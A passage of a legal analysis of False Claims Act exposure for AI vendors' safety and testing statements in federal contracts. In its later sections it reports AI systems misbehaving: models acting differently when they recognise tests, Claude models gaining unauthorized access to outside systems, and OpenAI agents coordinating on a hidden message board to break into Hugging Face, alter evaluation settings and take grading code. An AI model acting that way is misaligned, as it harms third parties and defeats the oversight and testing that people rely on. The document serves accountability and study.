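The government also reserves the right to run its own automated assessments of the product for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and it can suspend use of the model at any time. According to Zava, the government can run its benchmarks on the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for government users, and the contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools. An agency could then compare the vendor's results with its own results for the product it uses. This would help with the problem in the Georgia Tech case, where the reported score allegedly did not describe any real system. But agencies have no duty to run tests, and one that finds a weakness and keeps paying may make a later suit harder to win.

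### How the drafts differed

GSA's first draft, from March 2026, was much broader. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have put the clause into every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", whether or not they involved a language model. The draft would have required contractors to report security incidents within 72 hours and then send daily updates, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). They would also have had to certify in writing that they had deleted government data, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026).

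The June draft narrowed the clause to LLMs that process government data and exempted those embedded in common products (Parker Poe, *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding*, 2026). The final text, however, expressly covers document and productivity tools that contain an LLM. The June draft still applied the duties to the entire LLM supply chain (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). It would also have let the government test models without warning against undisclosed benchmarks (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). To help contractors, it added a trade-secret exception to the documentation duties and a chance to fix a breach before termination (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks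 Feedback*, 2026).

GSA made most of these changes to address industry's objections, and several of them reduced what vendors must vouch for. The largest reduction is probably that fewer companies have to make statements at all, since the June draft would have bound a developer simply for building the model.

### The White House memorandum and its "material" label

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, had already told them what to ask AI vendors for. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by OMB director Vought (2025), implements "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. Under the order's two principles, LLMs that agencies buy must be truthful when users ask for facts, and they must be politically neutral.

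The memorandum, M-26-04, binds agencies, so a vendor has a duty only when an agency writes one into a solicitation or contract. Agencies have had to do this for every LLM purchase they began after December 11, 2025. They should also amend older contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB renews it. It exempts national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply it to those too.

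Every solicitation for an LLM must request at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which says what customers may and may not do with the product
- a model card, system card or data card
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles

An agency that wants more information can ask how the developer trained the model, what instructions the model receives before a user types anything, which outputs its filters block, and how the model scored on tests of bias, honesty and accuracy. It can also ask whether the vendor altered the product to comply with another country's regulations. The memorandum mentions red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but only as a way of finding bias. Agencies should avoid forcing vendors to reveal sensitive technical data such as model weights.

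System cards are on the list because they help an agency judge whether a model is truthful and neutral. But a developer writes one card for all readers. According to the memorandum, cards often include "identified risks and mitigations" along with test scores, and the largest developers' cards commonly report tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Vendors that submit these cards to comply with a rule about political bias therefore also put statements about catastrophic risk into federal procurement files.

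Under M-26-04, agencies also "should explicitly identify" the relevant documentation requirements as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract". The stated purpose of this label is to support terminating the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, and the memorandum never mentions the FCA. The government would still be likely to quote the label as proof of materiality in an FCA suit, though a court might not accept it.

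The label also applies specifically to the duty to supply information relevant to the two principles. A vendor that refuses to provide any card has plainly failed a labelled requirement, but if the request is read literally, a card with an invented test of biological risk satisfies it. The government would reply that the agency was asking for an accurate card, and that seems right. It would have more trouble arguing that the label covers a passage on biology when the agency requested the card to check for political bias. The label would much more clearly cover a false score on a neutrality test.

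### The Pentagon's templates

The Defense Department followed on October 20, 2026, with a memorandum from its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia. The memorandum gives purchasing staff three templates (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026). The office that needs the product uses the first to select which transparency requirements will apply. The second is language for the solicitation that lists the documents vendors must provide. The third is language for the contract's statement of work, which defines what the contractor must do.

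Tenaglia says compliance with the White House directives is mandatory but lets each part of the department adapt the wording to the risk of a purchase. A vendor may therefore have to make different statements in two Pentagon contracts for the same model. The guidance also suggests making the documents a formal part of the vendor's proposal, where a false one could support a claim of fraudulent inducement.

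### Which subjects the federal texts cover

The table sorts these duties by subject. "None" means that neither the GSA AI clause nor M-26-04 imposes the duty, and that Harper's account of the Pentagon guidance doesn't mention it. An agency could still add such a duty to its own contract.

| Subject | Binding federal text | What the vendor must state or supply | Main limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
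| Security of government data | GSA AI clause | Notice of a material violation within 72 hours, subcontractor attestations, a record of deletion | Applies only where the contract contains the clause | Wiley; Zava |
| Accuracy and neutrality | GSA AI clause; contract terms that M-26-04 tells agencies to include | A model, system or data card, a use policy, user resources; documentation and testing methods on request | The GSA duty is one of "reasonable efforts" | Will; Vought |
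| Changes to safeguards | GSA AI clause | Notice within seven days of identifying a change that weakens them | Probably does not cover weaknesses that existed at the time of sale | Will; Zava |
| Severe-risk testing | None | Nothing, though a card may describe such tests | The vendor chooses whether to test and what to report | Vought |
| Adherence to a safety framework | None | Nothing, though a bid may cite the framework | The framework binds the vendor only if the contract adopts it | Vought |

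The firmest duties concern data security, which the cybersecurity cases already covered. A vendor that misstates how it protects an agency's data could face a suit much like those against defence contractors, and the government would need no new legal theory to bring it. The last two rows of the table cover most of what a safety framework addresses.

### Testing duties elsewhere and California's rule on false statements

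Some laws and policies require AI testing, but none of the main ones requires a vendor to make a statement to an agency. Another OMB memorandum, M-25-21, tells agencies themselves to test AI for each particular high-impact use, such as deciding who receives benefits, before that use begins. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, including by adversarial testing. European regulators enforce that duty, and it doesn't affect an invoice to a US agency unless a bid or contract refers to it.

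California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, directly addresses false statements. It applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power, and most of its duties fall on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model. They must explain how they assess catastrophic risk, but the law does not prescribe particular tests. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

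SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

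Under SB 53, California's attorney general can act against a large developer for describing an invented test in its system card, even if the company has never sold anything to a government. The FCA applies only when there is a request for federal money, but it covers companies of any size. A small firm that adapts an open model for an agency and lies about testing it would probably fall outside SB 53, but could owe triple damages under the FCA. Unlike SB 53, the FCA also lets employees sue in the government's name.

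The California law may still help produce evidence for federal cases. Before 2026, a developer could avoid making false statements about its framework by not publishing one. Large developers must now publish one, and they are likely to send federal buyers the same framework and risk summaries they publish for California.

### How a public document becomes a statement to the government

Suppose a developer reports in its system card that outside biologists spent six weeks trying and failing to get dangerous instructions from the model. The developer wrote the passage for the public, but it could become part of a federal purchase in several ways.

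The simplest way for a card to become a statement to the government is for an agency to request it and the vendor to send it, as M-26-04 now makes routine. This holds even if the card was first published for other readers. Plaintiffs should therefore less often have to rely on an official who only read a card online and whose agency never received it from the vendor. But sending a card proves only that the agency had it. If the purchasing staff read only the section on political bias, the passage about the biologists may not have affected the sale.

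The connection is stronger if the agency used the passage to choose a winner. A footnote in M-26-04 allows agencies to use vendors' disclosures more broadly when they compare offers, provided the solicitation includes relevant evaluation factors. An agency could announce, for example, that it will give credit for managing severe risks. If a vendor cites the six-week test to earn that credit and win the contract, but the test never happened, the government can argue fraudulent inducement. The evaluators' written scores might show how much credit the test earned.

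The contract can also adopt a document, such as the vendor's safety framework, by attaching it or referring to it in the statement of work. This could make the framework's promises enforceable. If the framework says the vendor will not deploy a model above a certain level of risk without named safeguards, and the contract requires the vendor to follow the framework, deploying such a model without them is a breach of contract. An invoice that doesn't disclose the breach could then be false. A contracting officer could fill the last row of the table for that purchase by adding one sentence to the contract. Vendors may resist because a framework they can normally rewrite at will would become harder to change during the contract.

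After the award, vendors may supply testing methods on request or explain in a seven-day notice how they evaluated a change. M-26-04 also suggests that agencies consider asking for updated disclosures when a vendor adds AI features. A false statement at this stage cannot have induced the original award, but it could support later invoices or persuade the agency to extend the contract.

Many agencies buy models through a reseller or integrator, which may not know that a passage in the developer's model card is untrue. If the developer supplied the card for use in a federal bid, the developer may have caused a false claim. That argument is weaker if the reseller downloaded the card from the developer's website and attached it to the bid without telling the developer, who may not have known that the card would be used in a federal sale.

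A card can also go out of date. If a vendor attached one to a bid eight months and several updates after the model's release, that would invite a dispute like the one in the Georgia Tech case over which system a result describes. Vendors can avoid most of this risk by writing the date and exact version on the card and telling the agency what has changed since.

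## When a statement about testing, a framework or an incident is false

Even when a vendor's statement is part of a federal purchase, a plaintiff has to prove it false. That is easy if the vendor invented a test and hard if it gave an optimistic opinion. Courts worked out most of the rules in cases about hospices, armed guards and drug makers, and they still disagree on some of them.

### The forms of falsity

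The simplest false claim is a bill for something the vendor did not deliver. In *The False Claims Act's Shifting Landscape Amidst the Surge of AI*, Jonsson (2025) repeats a panel of lawyers' example of a contractor that bills for engineers' time when automated agents did the work.

Express false certifications are nearly as simple. If a subcontractor certifies that it deleted an agency's data but still has it, the plaintiff only has to compare the statement with the facts to show that the statement is false.

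Implied certification is harder, because the falsehood lies in what the vendor left out. The leading case, *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), began at a counselling centre in Massachusetts where only a few employees held the licences they needed, according to Horty Springer's *Universal Health Servs., Inc. v. U.S. ex rel. Escobar* (2016). A teenager on Medicaid had a bad reaction to a drug a staff member prescribed, and later died of a seizure. The centre's bills did not state that its staff had licences, but they carried codes for services such as individual therapy, and identification numbers that corresponded to particular jobs. The Supreme Court reasoned that anyone reading such a bill would wrongly conclude that the centre had met the basic rules for staff in those jobs.

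The justices voted 8–0. Under their rule, as SCOTUSblog's *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* summarizes it, the claim for payment must make specific representations about the goods or services, and those representations must be misleading because the vendor did not disclose that it had breached a material requirement. The government need not have called the requirement a condition of payment. The "material" label that the White House memorandum recommends for AI contracts may therefore help a plaintiff, who can also win without it.

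Jonsson's panel described implied certification as a ban on failing to disclose an AI system's defects or limitations. That is broader than the *Escobar* rule, which requires the breach of a statute, regulation or contract term. A vendor may know of a serious weakness in its language model that breaches no requirement, and an invoice that omits the weakness is then probably not false.

The Court did not decide whether every invoice implies that the sender is entitled to payment, which could matter a great deal for software subscriptions. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held in *Rose v. Stephens Institute* (2018) that a plaintiff relying on implied certification must point to a specific representation. A bill reading "chatbot access, November, $40,000" might not contain one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California,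 although a relator can also sue wherever else a company does business.

Billing for a product by name can itself be a false statement about the product. In *United States ex rel. Campie v. Gilead Sciences* (2017), relators alleged that Gilead had put an ingredient from an unapproved factory into its HIV drugs. The Ninth Circuit held that by billing for the drugs by name, Gilead represented that they were the versions federal regulators had approved. No federal agency approves language models, so a vendor that bills for a model by name represents less about it. The vendor could be representing more if the contract defined the name as a particular version with particular safeguards.

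The closest case to an invented AI test score is *United States ex rel. Badr v. Triple Canopy* (2017). The government alleged that Triple Canopy supplied guards for an air base in Iraq who could not pass the marksmanship test in its contract, and that a supervisor had false scorecards put in their files. The invoices billed only for "guards". The Fourth Circuit, which includes Virginia and Maryland, held that billing this way was a misleading half-truth. A vendor that invents a required test score and then bills for "the model" would have trouble distinguishing its case.

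Fraudulent inducement covers lies told to win a contract. In *United States ex rel. Marcus v. Hess* (1943), electrical contractors had rigged their bids for public works, and the Supreme Court held that the fraud extended to every payment that followed. On that reasoning, if an AI vendor lies to win a contract, its later invoices can be false even if it delivers the model on time and the figures are correct. But the lie must be the bidder's. In Federal News Network's *Winning a government contract may not end scrutiny* (2026), Zach Prince warns against confusing a bidder's material misrepresentation with problems in the agency's evaluation. A vendor has not lied, for example, if it accurately reports that it tested a model only in English and an evaluator gives it credit for testing in Arabic.

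*Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a criminal case, supports the inducement theory. Stamatios Kousisis and his employer, a painting company, won contracts to restore a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia by promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, but that business only passed along paperwork. The painting was satisfactory, and Kousisis argued that he had not defrauded anyone because the state got the work it paid for. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the convictions, holding that a lie that induces a deal can be wire fraud even if the defendant did not mean to cause a financial loss. The decision concerned a criminal statute, which requires proof of intent beyond reasonable doubt, and did not settle how to measure damages under the FCA. But it makes it harder for a vendor accused of inducement to defend itself by showing that its model worked well.

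### Whether an expert's judgment can be false

Many statements about AI risk are judgments, and the closest precedents are hospice cases. Medicare pays for hospice care only when a doctor certifies that the patient will probably die within six months if the illness runs its normal course. Doctors often disagree about this prognosis, and some patients live much longer.

In *United States v. AseraCare* (2019), the government's medical expert reviewed a sample of 223 patients and concluded that 123 had not qualified. The company's expert disagreed. A jury found most of the disputed claims false, but the trial judge threw out the verdict. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, agreed that a reasonable difference of opinion between doctors does not make a certification false. It required the plaintiff to show an objective falsehood, for example that the doctor signed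 without looking at the patient's records, did not believe the certification, or reached a conclusion that no reasonable doctor would have reached.

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, rejected that test six months later in *United States ex rel. Druding v. Care Alternatives* (2020). The relators' expert had found that the records did not support hospice care in about a third of the periods under review. The hospice's expert would have certified all the patients. The court held that a jury could decide between them. In its view, the Eleventh Circuit had confused whether an opinion is wrong (falsity) with whether the speaker knew it was wrong (scienter).

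The Ninth Circuit also did not require an objective falsehood. In *Winter v. Gardens Regional Hospital* (2020), it held that a doctor's opinion can be false if the doctor does not honestly hold it or if it implies facts that do not exist. In 2021, the Supreme Court declined to resolve the disagreement.

Suppose a developer tells an agency its model poses little risk of helping with cyberattacks, and a qualified outside expert thinks the risk is high. The expert's opinion alone would not get the case to a jury in the Eleventh Circuit, but it might in the Third. In California, the plaintiff would do best to look for an email in which the developer's staff rejected the official view, or for evidence that the opinion implied a test nobody had run.

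AI judgments are harder to check than hospice certifications in one respect. Doctors at least agree on the question, which is whether the patient will probably die within six months. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that AI companies do not make standardized claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. If a vendor claims "low risk" without defining it, two experts who disagree about the claim may be answering different questions.

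### Six sentences about testing

The table takes six sentences of the kind that appear in system cards and bids, starting with the easiest to prove false.

| Sentence | Can a plaintiff prove it false? | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "We ran this evaluation on this version on this date." | Yes | Computer logs, bills for computing time, staff calendars |
| "The model refused 95 per cent of the test's dangerous requests." | Yes, if the scoring rules survive | The model's answers, the rules and the original scores |
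| "Our filters screen every conversation for help with biological weapons." | Yes, with one exception | Records of which traffic went through the filters |
| "Outside experts found no evidence that the model can help build such a weapon." | Yes, if they did find some; otherwise only as a half-truth | The experts' full report and their terms of access |
| "We test our models rigorously before release." | Rarely, unless there was almost no testing | Release schedules, test plans |
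| "The risk is low." | Only in special circumstances | Internal messages, the analysis behind the rating |

The sentence about running an evaluation specifies an event, a version and a date. If the logs show that the company tested an earlier version, the sentence is false, even if the two versions were similar. Whether the difference mattered is a question of materiality.

A percentage also depends on the scoring rule. If a model answers a question about malware with a general warning and two useful hints, one reviewer might count the answer as a refusal and another might not. Results also vary by chance. If a model's true refusal rate is 95 per cent, a test of 200 requests will usually give a result between 92 and 98 per cent, so a plaintiff who repeats the test and gets 93 per cent has not shown that a claim of 95 per cent was false. A result of 60 per cent under the same rules would be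 strong evidence that it was.

A repeat test also requires the original model. Fina and Suzor warn that models are retrained and adjusted, so the version the government bought may no longer exist by the time of a lawsuit. Developers release most large language models in fixed versions and could avoid this problem by storing each version with its filters and instructions. But they replace versions often, and a suit may stay under seal for years.

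The word "every" makes the sentence about filters easy to disprove. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those classifiers did not run on one set of chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in a risk report, and nothing suggests that it had told a federal buyer that the classifiers covered every chat. But if a vendor with such a gap had certified that its filters covered all traffic, a plaintiff could prove the certification false without an expert.

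Outside experts who did not look hard can often say truthfully that they found "no evidence." If they had two afternoons with an early version, that statement may be literally accurate and still mislead a reader who assumes a serious study. *Escobar* helps a plaintiff here by analogy, because the Court took its half-truth rule from the ordinary law of fraud. A vendor can protect itself by stating how long the experts had and what they could use.

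Some models behave differently when they recognize a test. The limitations section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. A developer that discloses this problem has a good answer to a claim that its clean test results misled anyone. It loses that answer if it knows its model recognized most of the tests and reports only the clean results.

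Courts are likely to treat "rigorously" as sales talk because it has no agreed meaning. A statement that cites an official standard can be nearly as hard to check. The law firm O'Melveny points out that NIST's AI guidance is high-level and does not explain what compliance should look like for different companies, and it expects plaintiffs to exploit that lack of clarity. But the vagueness also helps defendants, because a vendor can "follow" general guidance in many ways. Defence contractors don't have that freedom with NIST's 110 security requirements.

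### Inadequate evidence for a low-risk rating

"The risk is low" is the hardest of the six sentences to prove false, and Anthropic's report contains a real example. Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. The company rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low", and considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and has gone undetected. In February it had rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low", according to The Next Web, and in August it raised the rating to "low". The change does not make the February rating false. A plaintiff would need evidence that Anthropic did not believe that rating when it gave it, or that the rating implied untrue facts.

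METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed the August rating. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

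A court would have difficulty finding the rating false based on that review, even in the Third Circuit, because the outside experts agreed with the conclusion. They objected only to the argument for it, and a poor argument does not make its conclusion false.

The result would change if the vendor had made a claim about the evidence itself. "Our testing rules out dangerous misalignment" is a much stronger claim than "the risk is low", and the METR review would be good evidence against it. "Our monitoring would catch a serious attempt at sabotage" is also stronger, because it describes what a particular system can do. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples, withheld from the public version, that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If a vendor gave an agency only the public version of such a report, a plaintiff could argue that the omission made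 the description of its monitoring a half-truth. The vendor would reply that it had legitimate reasons to withhold security details and had said it was withholding some material.

A company can defend an honest report in court even if the report needs more work. For example, METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would help in some places.

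Ratings tied to a threshold are easier to challenge. In November METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its second review of the August report, this time with access to a private version and other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If the threshold is clearly defined, the statement "we have not crossed the threshold" can be false in a way that "the risk is low" cannot. A plaintiff would still have to show that the models more likely than not had crossed it, which is a higher standard than plausibility.

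### Promises in a safety framework

A safety framework consists largely of promises, and a promise is false if the company did not intend to keep it when making it. Breaking the promise later does not by itself make it false. The Second Circuit applied that rule in *United States ex rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans* (2016), a mortgage case under a different fraud statute. Countrywide had promised in its contracts to sell loans of a certain quality and then knowingly delivered worse ones. The court threw out penalties of more than $1.2 billion because nobody had proved that the company already meant to break its promise when it signed.

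A developer's promise not to release a model above a certain level of risk works in the same way. If executives had already agreed to release the model whatever the tests showed, the promise was false when it was made, and a bid that included it could support a claim of fraudulent inducement. If they changed their minds a year later under pressure from a competitor, the promise was not false when it was made, and the plaintiff would need a contract that had adopted the framework containing it.

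Most frameworks also let the developer revise them. Anthropic's August report lists changes to two of its thresholds since the previous report, one for automating AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, has criticized the company for dropping an earlier commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Whether or not the changes were justified, a vendor that promises to follow "our framework, as we may amend it" can usually avoid a breach by amending the framework first.

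An agency that adopts a framework can prevent this by naming a dated version in the contract. A statement about past or present compliance is also easier to test than a promise. For example, "We complied with version 3.0 of our framework when we released this model" is either true or false, at least where the framework is specific.

Many statements in a vendor's certification use words such as "reasonable", "appropriate" and "sufficient", so whether they are true depends on a judgment about the vendor's effort. Anthropic's conclusion that its "threat modeling is sufficient" is an example. A court can decide what is reasonable, as juries do in negligence cases. But a plaintiff in a fraud case must show that the vendor's work fell outside the range that reasonable people would accept, and the field has few settled practices to compare it with. A claim of "reasonable efforts" to test for a danger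 is false, however, if the vendor has no tests, no staff for the job and no record of having considered the danger.

Consider a commitment that might appear in almost any bid:

> We rigorously test our models for dangerous cyber capabilities before deployment and apply appropriate safeguards.

A vendor could rewrite it as follows, with an invented model, test and results:

> From November 3 to November 14, 2026, we ran all 400 prompts in version 2.1 of the Harbor cyber-misuse test on Alder 4, build 4.0.3, five times each. We used the filters and system instructions we deliver under this contract. Two of our security staff scored the answers by the attached rules and found prohibited help in 46 of 2,000 attempts (2.3 per cent). We have kept all the answers. We have not changed the build, filters or instructions since November 14. If we change any of them, or learn that a sentence here is wrong,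 we will tell the contracting officer within seven days and before we send another invoice. Our head of security signed this statement on December 1, 2026.

Naming the build, filters and instructions prevents a dispute like the one in the Georgia Tech case over which system a score described. The number of attempts lets the agency estimate how much the result might vary by chance, and the attached rules define what counted as prohibited help. Because the vendor has kept the answers, another reviewer can score them again. Because the vendor must correct errors before the next invoice, it cannot stay silent about a known mistake until the contract ends.

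The vendor claims much less in the rewritten version than in the original. It does not claim that the model is safe, or even that the Harbor test is a good one, so an agency that wants to know those things will need another source. An honest vendor should still prefer the rewritten version, because nobody can later argue about what the vendor meant by "rigorously".

### Incidents and the duty to speak

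A vendor that says nothing about an accident has usually not made a false statement. Silence becomes a problem if the contract requires a report, or if leaving out the accident makes something else the vendor said misleading. Even then, an FCA plaintiff must connect the omission to a payment.

The GSA AI clause sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting a material violation and a seven-day deadline for reporting a change that weakens safeguards, but neither applies to AI accidents in general. A vendor could therefore have an incident serious enough to describe at length on its website and not have to notify the agency.

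A vendor's incident report may be inaccurate. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic described three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Its search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had mistakenly not included a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. In August, while gathering material for METR, the company found those transcripts and a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

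In July, the company could truthfully say "Our search found three incidents," but "There have been only three incidents" would have been false. The error would have been honest, and the company would have lacked scienter if it had searched with reasonable care. Suppose a vendor had certified the second statement to an agency and then found a fourth incident. It could no longer repeat the number, and if the contract required accurate incident reports, an invoice it submitted without correcting the number could be false. The date someone first opened the fourth transcript would be important evidence.

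Explanations are harder to test than counts. One of Calvin's complaints, which Mowshowitz reproduces, concerns a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the hacking incidents were best understood as the result of "the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back. A letter to Congress is not a request for payment, but if a vendor gave the same explanation to an agency deciding whether to renew a contract, a court would have to separate the fact that someone had set up the test wrongly from the opinion about why the model then acted as it did.

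### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI has also said that on July 19 five agents ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

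No FCA case over the break-in is publicly known. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That complaint is about what the company did, whereas an FCA case would need a false statement connected to a payment. The GSA AI clause did not become mandatory until October, so the rest of this example is hypothetical. It assumes a developer has the same accident while selling a related model to an agency under duties like those in the clause.

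The 72-hour deadline would apply only if the accident violated the clause, whose main purpose is to protect government data. An attack on another company during an internal test probably would not violate it if no agency data was involved. The commands on the developer's own computers are more worrying because, if those machines held the agency's files, the developer might have failed to safeguard them and would then have 72 hours to report it. The developer would also have to find out quickly whether the machines held those files.

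The seven-day deadline probably would not apply at first, because the accident did not change the model that the agency uses. But the developer's investigators might trace the behaviour to a recent training update and find that the same update had made the agency's model more willing to work around restrictions. The developer would then have identified a change that weakened its safeguards, and the seven days would begin.

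The developer's earlier statements could cause more trouble than either deadline. If its bid had included a system card stating that its test agents "run in isolation from one another", the message board would show that the statement was false. If the developer believed the statement, it would have a good defence to fraudulent inducement, but that defence would be weaker if an engineer had reported the message board before the company submitted the bid. If the contract required isolated testing, an invoice sent after the discovery could also be false under the half-truth rule, provided that it described the service in enough detail.

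The developer would then have to describe the accident to its customers. A notice saying that agents "accessed one outside company's systems" would be accurate but would omit the commands on the developer's own computers, and an agency might reasonably read it as a full account. If the agency relied on the notice to extend the contract, the developer would have to explain a half-truth. It could avoid this by adding that the investigation was continuing and that it had not yet ruled out effects on its own systems.

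### Two disputes over claimed accuracy

Some governments and reporters have already challenged AI companies' figures, though not under the FCA. In September 2024 Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarized patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals had given the company patient data. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning its software almost never invented something dangerous. Paxton's office concluded the figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals.

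To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of severe errors was "less than one in 100,000", Pieces would have needed reviewers to check roughly 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. When reviewers find none, the upper limit on the true rate at that confidence level is about three divided by the number of summaries they checked. The claim also depends on the definition of "severe", which the company chose itself.

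Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed either to define any such figure in its advertising and explain the calculation, or to have an independent auditor support the claim. The case rested on Texas's deceptive trade practices law, and the settlement does not establish that the figures were false. But if a vendor used an unsupported error rate to sell similar software to a federal hospital, the government could allege fraudulent inducement on the same facts.

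The second dispute involves Rhombus Power, which has won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Rhombus, the defence AI company in Federal News Network's November 2026 interview, sells software meant to forecast events such as missile launches. Its chief executive, Anshu Roy, said the software had predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine months ahead, "almost to the day", and told Ukraine's defence minister that the forecast was accurate to within 12 hours. *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*, an October investigation by the watchdog group POGO, cites former employees, officials, emails and military assessments indicating that the company often failed to deliver what it advertised.

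Roy also claimed on a podcast that about 25,000 of the software's roughly 32,000 predictions in 2023, or 78 per cent, were accurate, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump’s Defense Department*. Whether that is impressive depends on how hard the predictions were. A program that predicts every morning that North Korea will not launch a missile will be right most of the time. To test the figure, an investigator would need the full list of predictions, the date the company made each one, and the rule for deciding which ones came true.

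The Ukraine claim is easier to check because it concerns one forecast. If Rhombus has a dated record of that forecast, the record will show how many other dates the software had suggested. But Roy made these claims on a podcast, in public appearances and to a foreign minister, and an FCA plaintiff would have to connect them to a federal payment. A proposal or briefing that repeated them to an American command would be much better evidence.

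A former Rhombus vice president sued the company in the summer of 2026, accusing it of failing to report foreign contacts and of mishandling classified information to "falsely inflate" the capabilities of products it sold overseas. Rhombus told POGO that an outside law firm had found nothing to corroborate his allegations. POGO also reports that military staff had complained about the product and that officials at one command thought the company was using its connections to cover up failures. Those complaints support the argument that the forecasts were poor, but they also show that some of the customers knew this.

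## Proving that the vendor knew and that the agency cared

A plaintiff who proves that a vendor's statement was false must still prove scienter, meaning that the vendor knew it was false, and materiality, meaning that the truth could have changed the agency's decision to pay. Evidence of scienter comes mostly from the vendor's own emails and test records, and evidence of materiality mostly from how the agency behaved. Both elements are harder to prove if the vendor told the agency the truth in time.

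### What counts as knowing

The Supreme Court's main decision on scienter, *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), concerned drug prices. The public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid often cap what they pay a pharmacy at its "usual and customary" charge to the public. SuperValu and Safeway offered discounts for years but reported their higher retail prices. According to the decision's official summary, the relators had evidence that the companies believed the discounted prices were the correct ones and tried to stop regulators from finding out about them. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had still ruled for the companies. In its view, a reasonable person could have read "usual and customary" to mean the retail price, so it did not matter what the companies actually thought.

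The justices unanimously rejected that reasoning. Scienter depends on what the defendant thought when it submitted the claim, and any of three states of mind is enough:

- Actual knowledge means that the defendant is aware the claim is false.
- Deliberate ignorance means that the defendant is aware of a substantial risk that its statement is false and intentionally avoids finding out.
- Reckless disregard means that the defendant is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claim is false and submits it anyway.

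The Court did not find the companies liable, and a defendant that honestly misreads an unclear rule still has a defence. But a defendant cannot escape liability merely because someone else might have misread the rule honestly.

AI contracts contain plenty of unclear wording. The GSA AI clause, for example, requires notice of a material change that decreases a model's guardrails. If a vendor's lawyer writes "this update clearly needs a notice, but let's wait until after the renewal", hiring an expert two years later to argue that the change was not material will do little to help the vendor. If the lawyer had written a short note at the time explaining why she thought no notice was due, and believed what she wrote, the vendor would have a good defence even if a court later disagreed with her.

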